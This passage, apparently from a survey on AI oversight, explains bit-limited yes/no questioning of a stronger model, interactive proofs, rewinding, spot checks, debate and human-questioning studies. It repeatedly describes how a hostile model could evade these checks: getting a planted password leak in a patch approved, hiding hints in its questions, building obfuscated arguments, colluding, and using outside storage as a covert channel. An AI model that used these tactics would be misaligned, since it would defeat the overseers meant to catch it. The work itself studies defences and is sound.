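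Haiku doesn't have to send its questions to Opus. The problem and Haiku's first attempt determine the questions, so a second copy of Haiku running next to Opus can reproduce them, provided both copies run identically. Opus's side then has to send back only the ten answers, at one bit each. By comparison, a full reply from Opus averaged 1,083 tokens (words or pieces of words), or up to about 18,000 bits, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

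Rinberg and colleagues used eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. To see what Opus contributed, they also had Haiku answer its own questions. In a third arrangement, Opus both wrote and answered the questions, and Haiku only had to solve the problem. The table covers four of these sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MBPP (short programming tasks), AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields). It includes only problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not, and shows the share that Haiku got right after the ten answers, averaged over three trials.

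| Test | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| HLE | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

The paper's summary reports that ten questions recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the models on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Most of this came from Haiku rechecking its own work. Opus's answers added 4.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.4 on HLE. On MBPP they added 1.5 points, which is less than one problem out of 44, and on AIME Haiku did better without them. The 72% comes from 12 number theory problems, where Haiku recovered 67% by itself. The largest gain from Opus's answers on any of the eight tests was 9.2 points, in geometry.

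Opus was trying to help, and it may have had the correct answers. It did according to the paper's main text, but an appendix describes it as working from its own solutions. In a further experiment, Opus definitely had the correct answers. Of all the problems Haiku had failed, including those Opus had failed too, Haiku recovered 31.0% on GSM8K with Opus's help and 23.4% without it. With and without help, it recovered 17.9% and 15.1% on MBPP, 7.8% and 5.2% on HLE, and 17.6% and 19.6% on AIME. So even a cooperative model that has the right answer may add only a few percentage points when it can answer Haiku's questions only with "yes" or "no".

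Opus's advantage almost disappeared in a more realistic version, where Opus had to rely on its own solution. Haiku asked five questions at a time, and a judge model ended the exchange if it rated Haiku's revised solution at least 7 out of 10. Across the eight tests, Haiku recovered 22.0% on average with Opus's answers and 21.9% with its own. The judge often stopped the exchange after the first five questions, which may explain part of the drop.

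Asking 100 questions instead of ten didn't help much either. Recovery rose from 23.3% to 27.6% on GSM8K and from 6.9% to 9.8% on AIME, but fell slightly on MBPP and HLE. This is a bad trade for safety, because the multiplier on harm rises from 1,024 to about 10^30.

Some of the recoveries on the hardest tests may have been luck. When the researchers asked Haiku to redo 39 AIME problems that it had previously solved, it failed 59% of them. Its results vary so much between attempts that a single failure doesn't show that it can't solve a problem.

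### What the answers did

In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus had answered "yes" to every question. For instance, Haiku asked whether it had applied a 10% tax only to the non-food items, Opus said yes, and Haiku then corrected a mistake elsewhere. In another 37%, most answers were "yes" but one or two exposed a misunderstanding. In one problem, somebody pressed a button "10 times more" than a friend, and Haiku asked whether this meant the friend's number plus ten times that number. Opus answered "no", which was the correction Haiku needed.

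If four answers in five are "yes", each answer carries about 0.72 bits on average instead of one, so ten answers carry about seven bits. The limit on harm stays at 2^10 × p rather than falling to 2^7 × p, because a hostile model can still send any of the 1,024 sequences, whatever the usual proportions.

One published transcript shows how hard it is to tell whether an answer helped. An AIME problem asks for the number of polynomials p(x) = x³ + ax² + bx + c, with integer coefficients from −20 to 20, for which exactly one integer m other than 2 satisfies p(m) = p(2). Haiku asked whether c could take all 41 values, and whether the answer was therefore 41 times the number of suitable pairs (a, b). Opus answered "no" to both, and the paper credits these answers with correcting a critical error.

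Both answers were wrong. The coefficient c appears on both sides of p(m) = p(2) and cancels out, so it can take any of its 41 values. With 18 suitable pairs, the correct answer is 18 × 41 = 738. Haiku somehow arrived at 738 even though Opus had told it that the right method was wrong. Opus presumably wasn't trying to mislead anyone, yet the researchers who chose the transcript mistook two false answers for good advice. An engineer reviewing a session that ended well could easily make the same mistake about a model with worse intentions.

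The experiment measured how much help ten answers can give. It didn't test a model that was trying to mislead Haiku, so it doesn't show how often such a model could turn a correct solution into a wrong one or get a flaw into Haiku's code.

### Weak questioners ask poor questions

Rinberg and colleagues describe two ways the exchange failed. Sometimes Haiku checked every step of a solution that had started wrongly. In one algebra problem, it made a mistake in the setup and never asked about it. It asked about each step of its factorisation instead, and Opus truthfully confirmed them all. In other cases Haiku was too confused to ask anything useful. This was most obvious in programming, where it asked whether a function should reject a negative radius, or whether type hints would be a good idea, when the bug was somewhere else.

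Both failures could happen to the engineer. If all ten questions were about the renaming, a hostile model could answer every one honestly.

The paper also gives an example meant to show the limits of yes-or-no questions in general. A small model may be unable to work out the first five decimal places of √17, and the researchers conclude that no sequence of yes-or-no questions would then help. This seems too strong. There are 100,000 possible sets of five decimals, and the model could start by asking whether the right one, read as a single number, is at least 50,000. Each answer halves what remains, so 17 questions are enough, although ten would still leave about 98 possibilities. The model could then check the result by multiplication, since 4.12310² is slightly below 17 and 4.12311² is slightly above. If Opus had answered any question falsely, the check would fail.

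Christiano's method for extracting a proof works by the same kind of halving. The questioner must be able to divide up the possible answers and recognise the right one, but doesn't need to be able to find it directly. Haiku's questions about its own solution did neither. The engineer can do both when looking for a faulty file among forty, but can do neither when the patch contains a kind of attack they have never heard of. That case shows the difficulty better than √17 does.

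An obvious remedy is to let the stronger model write the questions. When Opus wrote them, recovery rose from 37.9% to 51.5% on MBPP, about six more problems out of 44, and from 7.9% to 13.1% on HLE, about eleven more out of 206. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in place of Haiku, recovery on AIME was 6.8% when GPT-OSS-120B wrote the questions and 13.7% when Opus did, but the difference on MBPP was less than a point.

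A question can contain a hint. If Opus asks, "Does your function compare values only within each pair?", Haiku learns where to look before it gets an answer. Haiku sees all ten questions when it revises its solution, so it receives more than the ten bits in the answers. Part of the improvement may come from these hints rather than from better-aimed questions. The researchers had Opus ask the questions to simulate a future weak model that is better at asking them, and they expect the weak model to ask its own questions in any real system.

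If an untrusted model took Opus's place, the safeguard would be lost, because the model would choose the topics and could put arguments, false claims or instructions into the wording of its questions. The limit of 2^k × p would no longer apply, since it depends on the answers being the model's only channel.

The researchers suggest improving the weak model's questions with better prompts, training on transcripts of successful sessions, or reinforcement learning that rewards recovered problems. But if Opus is always honest during that training, the weak model may also learn to believe whatever it hears. The engineer could more simply get the ten questions from a colleague who knows more about security. AI control research, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are working against their operators, also studies trusted models that consult untrusted ones.

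The weak model can also skip the questions, write N complete solutions and have the strong model pick the best. The choice takes log₂ N bits, or ten bits for 1,024 solutions. Rinberg and colleagues tried a version of this and found that it made the responses longer, which cancelled the savings in data, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Every solution comes from the trusted model, so a hostile Opus could do no worse than pick the most harmful of the 1,024. But Opus can't contribute an idea of its own. If Haiku writes 1,024 reviews of the patch and none mentions what line 412 does, Opus can't point it out.

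## Interactive proofs and program checking: random questions that expose a false answer

A questioner who doesn't know where a flaw might be can still catch a false answer if the answerer can't predict the questions. Complexity theorists have studied this since the 1980s through interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier questions the prover to test it. The verifier doesn't trust the prover and chooses every question.

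Ten yes-or-no answers gave the engineer little protection because a hostile model could predict which answers would get the patch approved. An interactive proof keeps the prover of a false claim from knowing which answer will pass.

### Which graph did it come from?

A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. For example, three lines that meet at one dot form a star, and three lines end to end form a chain. Both have four dots, but no renaming turns the star into the chain, because only the star has a dot with three lines. Two graphs with thousands of dots may have no such obvious difference, and there are far too many renamings to try.

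Suppose a prover claims that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. If they were isomorphic, the prover could show it by writing down a renaming of the dots that turns one graph into the other, but there is no obvious short proof that no such renaming exists. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that a short conversation is enough. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick G or H, randomly renames that graph's dots, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from.

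If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the two originals, so a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If the claim is false, shuffling G produces the same graphs as shuffling H, with the same probabilities, so the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin and the prover can only guess. A cheating prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million.

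This guarantee, called soundness, means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small, stated probability, whatever the prover does. Completeness is the matching guarantee that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness here holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so nobody has to estimate how capable the prover is. The verifier only has to shuffle labels and keep a coin flip secret.

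Soundness doesn't force the prover to be helpful. A prover that deliberately gives wrong answers makes the verifier reject, but the verifier still doesn't know whether the graphs are isomorphic. The 2012 oracle that kept answering "undetermined" could withhold the truth in the same way.

### How much a conversation can prove

In 1990 Adi Shamir completed the proof of a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems that a weak verifier can settle by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The theorem states that these two sets are the same. One such problem is deciding who wins a board game from a given position, if the number of moves is limited in the same way as the memory. Nobody could read through every line of play, but a verifier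 can check the prover's answer in a fairly short conversation.

The method turns the computation into polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) agree at no more than d points. If the prover sends a false polynomial of degree 10 and the verifier picks a point at random from a million numbers, the chance that the false polynomial gives the right value there is at most ten in a million. A false statement about one step of a long calculation therefore produces a discrepancy at almost every point the verifier might pick. Each round reduces the claim to a smaller claim about a random point, until the verifier can do the remaining arithmetic alone.

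A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers who can't communicate. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson proposed this in 1988, and László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund later showed that it works for claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. A single prover can adjust each answer to fit the earlier questions. To catch this, the verifier can ask one prover a series of questions and repeat one of them, picked at random, to the other. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so it can't adjust its answer to match what the first makes up along the way.

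The two provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so they can be copies of the same model. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that two oracles could collude by predicting each other's behaviour. In a two-prover proof, even a prover that predicts the other's strategy perfectly doesn't know which question the other received. AI debate also uses two provers, but its guarantees require one of them to be honest.

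### Checking a program with its own answers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied the same idea to ordinary software in 1989. A program checker questions a program that may have bugs, and either confirms its answer to one question, without certifying its other answers, or finds that the program is faulty. Suppose a program answers that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker can flip a coin to pick one of the graphs, randomly shuffle its vertices, and ask the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. The program should answer "yes" if the coin picked G and "no" if it picked H. If the program was wrong about G and H, it is very unlikely to give the expected answer in all of 20 rounds.

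Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple check for matrix multiplication in 1977. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check whether a program's answer C equals A × B, the checker makes a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, even in a single entry, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2. If the checker repeats this five times with a new random list each time, the probability that all five checks miss a wrong answer is at most 1/32.

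Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld (1990) went further and used a faulty program to get correct answers, a method they called self-correction. Suppose f is a linear function, meaning that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and the program gets f right on 99% of inputs. The user wants f(x), but x could be in the 1% that the program gets wrong. The user picks a random number r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first.

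For example, let f multiply a number by 7 and keep the remainder after division by 101, with all additions and subtractions also done on remainders. The user wants f(20) and picks r = 50. The program answers 86 for f(70) and 47 for f(50), and the difference is 39, which is f(20). If r is uniformly random, then so is x + r, because adding a fixed number only shifts the remainders, with 100 wrapping around to 0. Each question therefore gets a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating the procedure three times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority reduces this bound to about 0.12%.

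Self-correction protects against rare errors that ordinary testing tends to miss. Running 300 random tests will probably expose a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, but will almost certainly miss one that is wrong on one input in a million, and an attacker would choose that input carefully. With self-correction, the user never asks about the dangerous input directly, and the chance of a wrong result is at most two in a million.

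Self-correction requires a known relationship between the answer to one question and the answers to others. A linear function has one, but the engineer's patch isn't linear. For example, nobody can find out whether a password check accepts a particular secret word by adding a random number to the word and subtracting afterwards.

### Hiding the question

The random number also hides x. The questions 70 and 50 are each just as likely to come up whatever x is, so neither alone reveals anything about it. But anyone who sees both can subtract 50 from 70 to find that x is 20. A user with two separate copies of the program can send one question to each, so neither copy learns x.

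Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Kilian studied in the late 1980s how much a weak party can learn from a powerful answerer without revealing its question. Sometimes one masked question is enough. Suppose the user wants the power to which 2 must be raised to leave remainder 9 after division by 11. They pick r = 7 at random, multiply 9 by 2^7, and take the remainder after division by 11, which is 8. They then ask about 8 instead of 9, and the answer is 3. Subtracting 7 gives −4, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps, and 2^6 = 64 leaves remainder 9. The user already knows r, so they don't need to ask a second question that would reveal the original.

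They also found that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no such method can hide everything about the question except its length when the problem is NP-hard, as many scheduling and routing problems are. This limit applies to methods that hide the question even from someone with unlimited computing power.

If a trusted party could hide its questions this well, it would also defeat evaluation awareness, because a test question would look the same as a real one. Most questions in ordinary language can't be hidden this well. The engineer can't ask about line 412 without mentioning what it does, but they can ask about every file in the same words so that the question doesn't reveal which file worries them.

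### An answerer that remembers

Self-correction assumes that the program computes a fixed function, so that its answer to one question doesn't depend on the others. Suppose instead that the program stores the questions it receives and is designed to make the user calculate a false value for f(20). It answers f(50) correctly, with 47. When it then receives 70, it subtracts 50, identifies 20 as the user's input, and answers 87 instead of 86. The user calculates f(20) as 40 instead of 39. Such a program could answer correctly in all other cases and still make the result for its target input wrong every time, so the 2% limit no longer holds.

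A chatbot's input includes the whole conversation, so this assumption fails in ordinary use. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, restore it by rewinding the model. The model, acting as the prover, first carries out a long computation and commits to a complete record of it, which would be too long for the verifier to read. The verifier then saves a snapshot of the model's state and reloads it before each question about the record, so the model answers every question as if it were the first. Its answers are then the same as if it had written the record down before the questioning began.

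Ord's reset also erases the model's memory of the conversation, but it returns the model to a state before it had committed to anything. A model that starts from scratch for every question could end up with a different record each time. The snapshot is taken after the commitment, so restoring it keeps the record and erases only the questions.

Two separated provers can serve a similar purpose to rewinding, but less efficiently. The verifier compares the provers' answers to only one randomly chosen question, so its chance of rejecting a false claim is divided by the number of questions. With 80 questions, a method that should catch a cheat half the time would catch it about once in 160 runs. Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding avoids this loss.

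The guarantee requires control of everything the model can use as memory. Guan and colleagues warn that a prover with storage outside the snapshot would violate it, and the snapshot must also include any random numbers the model uses. A company that runs the model on its own machines can arrange this, but it would have to be careful about tools such as the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

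### Judgements with no formula

Classical interactive proofs need a complete mathematical description of the computation, because they turn its steps into polynomials. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why these proofs don't carry over directly to AI oversight, using the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. The contract is good if a competent person judges each passage to be correct. Nobody has a formula for that person's judgement, so the verifier can only show them a passage and record the answer.

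In complexity theory, a black-box function is something a computation can consult but not look inside, and a database or the web can serve as one. A proof method "relativizes" if it still works when the computation consults any black-box function, and IP = PSPACE does not relativize. A false report of what a lawyer thinks about clause 17 affects only that clause, whereas a false statement about one step of ordinary arithmetic leads to discrepancies almost everywhere.

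Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with an efficient verifier can verify every computation that queries a black-box function. If the computation's output depends on every value the function returns, and those values are random, the verifier has to check them all.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses a table to illustrate the sort of computation behind this result. Each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test. If the prover's molecule fails one of 1,000 tests, a verifier who repeats 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding the failure. The other 999 results don't help find it, because the outcomes are independent. In this example, the verifier's questions also reveal the secret, since a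 laboratory can't test a molecule without knowing what it is.

Chiesa and colleagues avoid the problem by having whoever answers for the black-box function digitally sign every answer. The prover can then use standard cryptography to show that it holds 1,000 signed passes for one molecule, without the verifier repeating any tests or learning which molecule it is. The method works for every computation, but everyone has to trust the signer, and it doesn't reduce the number of tests. A lawyer would still have to judge and sign every passage of the contract, though the signatures would help prove to others that the review took place.

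### Spot checks

To reduce the number of human judgements, Chen and colleagues consider only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black-box function's answers change. They argue that this requirement is natural for human judgement because people make mistakes, and a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much.

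In the simplest version of their method, the AI carries out the computation and records every question it puts to the black-box function, along with the answer. It sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of this record, after which it can't change the record without breaking the cryptography. It then proves by classical methods that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output, which is possible because this part is ordinary computation. Finally, the verifier picks some entries of the record at random, puts the same questions to the black-box function and compares the answers.

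Suppose the output is false and ε is 10%. Changing 10% or fewer of the true answers can't make the output false, so more than 10% of the recorded answers must be wrong. Each random check by a human therefore has a more than 10% chance of finding a wrong answer. The chance that 20 checks all miss is at most 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the chance that 44 all miss is below 1%. The number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the record.

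The engineer's question is not robust, because changing a single answer can change the correct verdict. Suppose the patch has 10,000 lines and only line 412 leaks the stored passwords. Changing the answer about that line changes the correct verdict from "reject" to "approve", and checking twenty random lines would miss it 99.8% of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but it doesn't help the engineer. If five people judge each line, there are 50,000 answers, and changing three of them is still enough to hide the leak. The computation is robust only up to two changed answers in 50,000, so ε is 2/50,000 and 2/ε is 50,000 checks. Spot checks work much better for questions where the evidence is spread widely, such as whether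 a contract is generally well drafted, than for finding one planted flaw.

The method also assumes that the honest prover can consult the black-box function itself. If the aim is to save human effort, the AI has to predict people's answers, and it will sometimes be wrong. An honest AI that predicts 99% of judgements correctly has only about an 82% chance of passing 20 checks, since the verifier rejects after one mismatch. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to catch a cheat.

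Chen and colleagues have a different protocol that needs only one query and no robustness, but it requires the black-box function to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into that form. They hope the protocol is a first step towards handling black-box functions that simple machine-learning models can learn, but nobody has shown that human judgement is one of these. They also leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to do. Their verifier must at least be able to describe the computation, and there is no agreed list of steps for deciding whether a patch is safe.

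### Eighty questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues improved the method for robust computations by replacing the cryptographic fingerprint with rewinding. They see avoiding cryptography as an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions that AI is increasingly scrutinizing. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that depends on those results. Proofs based on rewinding hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, so such discoveries wouldn't weaken them.

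They also built and tested the protocol. Their black-box function was a small image classifier that takes only six pixels of a handwritten digit as input and predicts the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether most of the predictions were a particular digit, such as 5. The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million.

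The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries at every size, and at the largest it made 840,000 times fewer queries than the full computation. The number hardly changed because it depends on the robustness, which had a median of about 0.31. At that value, each check misses a false output with probability at most 0.69, and the probability that 77 checks all miss it is below 2^−41. The whole protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most about one in a trillion. The verifier became faster than the full computation at about seven million views, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation.

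The timed runs measured how much computation was needed, and their provers were honest, so the security rests on the proof rather than on failed attempts to cheat. The researchers chose 50 images whose smallest computation was already fairly robust, and they assumed that saving and restoring the prover's state added no overhead, which would not hold for a large language model. They also point out that a majority vote doesn't really need a prover, because the verifier could have estimated the result itself from about 80 random views. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses some of them to choose the next questions, and the experiment did neither.

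### When the verifier is a person

Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. Let q be the highest probability with which a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability with which the person performs the check correctly. If the person's mistakes always favour the prover, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

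1 − c(1 − q).

For a matrix check with q = 0.5 and c = 0.99, this is 0.505 instead of 0.5. Each passed check divides a running score by this number, and the person rejects the claim if any check fails. They accept it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes five passed checks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds for any strategy the model uses, including strategies that adapt to the questions.

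Adding checks can make a true claim more likely to fail, because each check is another chance for the person to make a mistake or the honest model to give a poor answer, and a tired person makes more mistakes. In one worked example, the targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Five randomised matrix checks accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly, with the same total effort, accepts up to 6.2% of false claims because the person may get the long calculation wrong. The researchers assumed these human error rates rather than measuring them, and direct multiplication also meets both targets if its assumed mental load is halved.

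Their main example is a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, then checks requirements drawn at random. If there are 100 requirements and one conflict, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it, and it takes 299 draws to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. Checking all 100 once would be quicker and certain to find the conflict. As with the engineer's patch, random questions save work only when a false claim would show up in many places.

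The list of requirements is still useful because it lets the organiser follow up suspicions without losing the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, before each round, the person fix the probability that the next question will be drawn at random from the list. The rest of the time, the person can ask about whatever looks odd. If half the questions are random checks with q = 0.5, each round passes a false claim with a probability of at most 0.75, even if the other questions achieve nothing. A perfectly accurate person then needs 11 rounds instead of five to reach a risk of 5%. The model's answers can't influence the random questions. This is probably the theory's most practical answer to the problem of adaptive questioning, and the engineer could use it with a standing list of checks.

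### One language model questions another

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a system that uses the back-and-forth of an interactive proof but lacks its guarantees. One language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. Another, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the claim that looks weakest. If the verifier accepts and the prover never changed its answer, the system reports the answer with high confidence.

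The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The system reported 77% of its answers with high confidence, and 84.2% of those were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest. When the verifier had to make at least one challenge before accepting, it accepted 65% of answers, and 89.9% of those were correct.

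A much simpler method did at least as well. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and trusted it only if all eight answers agreed. They agreed on 72% of questions, and Sonnet was correct on 91.5% of those. This took eight model calls per question, while the conversations took about three, or six with the compulsory challenge. But the two methods caught different mistakes, and on the 54% of questions where both gave high confidence, 96.3% of the answers were correct.

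On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, 15.2% of the answers accepted by the same pair of models were correct, 7.1 percentage points less than among the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.0% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 31.0% of the rest. The verifier's confidence is therefore informative only if the verifier is competent enough in the subject, and a company would need questions with known answers to find out whether it is.

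The guarantees no longer hold because no part of the conversation has a known chance of exposing a false answer. The verifier looks for the weakest claim instead of drawing one at random, and a prover that can predict which claims look weak to a small model can prepare to defend them. The prover also writes the list of claims. To get a bad patch approved, it could offer five true and well-supported claims about the renaming and the date handling, leaving the verifier nothing false to challenge. Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, and they acknowledge that a strategic prover could defeat the system.

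## Judges who question one AI adviser or hear two AIs debate

A more capable questioner would have been harder to mislead than the small model in Sedoc and colleagues' experiment, but the trusted party is often the least capable participant. One alternative is to add a second, equally capable AI that has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes.

In debate, two sides argue for opposing answers before a judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question that adviser before deciding. The judge alone chooses the questions in consultancy, whereas debaters choose which of each other's claims to attack.

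An engineer who questions one AI adviser about a forty-file patch learns only about what they think to ask. In a debate, a second AI that has read all forty files can say, without being asked, that line 412 sends the stored passwords to an outside server. The engineer gains an expert but lets an untrusted model choose part of what gets discussed. This is fairly safe when the second AI names a flaw, because the engineer can check the line. It is less safe when the second AI reports no flaw, because the patch may be sound, the second AI may have missed something, or both AIs may want the patch approved.

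### The 2018 proposal

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Copies of a model would argue against each other, and training would reward whichever copy convinced the judge. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the model should learn that honest arguments win.

A board game shows why this might work. Suppose a judge knows the rules but plays badly, and wants to know whether White can force a win from a certain position. One debater says yes and plays White against the other, who says no. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the first debater is right, so the judge only has to recognise a won position at the end. The 2018 paper uses this idea to prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only short computations can settle any problem in PSPACE.

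An interactive proof with a single prover can solve the same set of problems as a debate, but it relies on the verifier's random questions to catch a cheating prover. In a debate the opponent does this, so the judge doesn't have to choose any questions. Debate also doesn't need a formula for the judge's opinion. If two AIs argue about a long contract and narrow their disagreement to clause 17, a lawyer can judge the dispute by reading that clause.

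The proof depends heavily on perfect play. A single game represents all the possible games only if each side finds the best moves, and a debater who overlooks the flaw in a liar's argument will lose. The paper's experiment was much simpler than an argument in words. Two programs took turns choosing the six pixels shown to a digit classifier like the one in the rewinding experiment. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

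### Cross-examination and obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could avoid refutation by using words ambiguously. For example, a debater might claim that the patch "keeps passwords private". When the opponent asks about network traffic, the debater says "private" means encrypted in transit. When the opponent asks about files on disk, the debater says it means that other users can't open them. Each reply sounds reasonable, and the opponent never gets a fixed claim to refute.

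Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the arguments that followed, so it can't adjust its definition to fit them. If its answer differs from what the opponent says later, the judge sees the contradiction. Rewinding a prover before each question works for the same reason, but the questions come from the trusted verifier rather than a rival AI.

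Cross-examination doesn't solve a second problem, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one. Suppose N is the product of two enormous primes, and a debater called Alice claims that N is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 100 ranges and makes a separate claim about each one, that no number in it divides N. Her opponent, Bob, can run a fast test which shows that N is not prime, so he knows that one of her 100 claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factor, and finding it could take longer than anyone has. If the rules require Bob to challenge a single claim, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one.

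In this example Bob could show the judge his test, but a debater who only has good reason to doubt a long argument may have no evidence as convincing. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. But if the judge accepted every argument in which the opponent couldn't find a flaw, Alice would win.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) respond by having Bob give the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

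Bob can give each of the hundred ranges a 99% chance of containing no factor. Ninety-nine of them do contain no factor, so Alice can correct his estimates for those by only one percentage point each. He is badly wrong about the remaining range, but if Alice points this out, she refutes her own claim. She therefore gains very little from having hidden the factor well.

For this to work, the rules must not let Alice win on such small corrections. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains that the theory requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. Alice's argument is unstable because it fails unless all hundred claims are certain. But an honest argument can also be unstable, such as the argument that a patch is safe because each of its 10,000 lines is safe. Spot checks fail on the same patch for a similar reason.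 The new rules also move control further from the trusted party, because the prover decides both how to divide the question and which part to examine.

Guan and Hou tried to train two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to play this game with questions about long stories, while larger models ruled on the final claims. The training failed. The players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that model size doesn't fully explain the failure, because incentives that work for ideal players may not lead gradient training to the same behaviour. That is plausible, but they trained only very small models. Before training, their estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about how a capable model would do.

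### Questioning an unreliable adviser

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of human questioning in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an unreliable language model to answer hard questions, some about factual knowledge and others about long stories they had no time to read in full. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information, which seemed to explain the improvement.

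*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found that on the factual questions, longer conversations went with worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. People probably ask more when a question is hard, so this doesn't mean that questioning made them worse. But it fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. If someone knows 40% of the answers and the model is right about 65% of the rest, the pair scores 79% without anyone detecting a single mistake. The strategy stops helping when a model knows everything its supervisor knows. It also can't explain the results on the story questions, where the reanalysis found no link between the length of a conversation and its success.

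They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice problems. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who questioned it were right only 69% of the time. Others who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The second experiment let the model suggest how to check its own answer. 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received six research questions written by GPT-4. This group got 73% right and the others 74%, so the suggestions didn't help.

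Experts thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested for problems it got wrong were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer. Although GPT-4 had no known motive to mislead anyone, participants in both groups became more confident in its wrong answers after doing their own research. They often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

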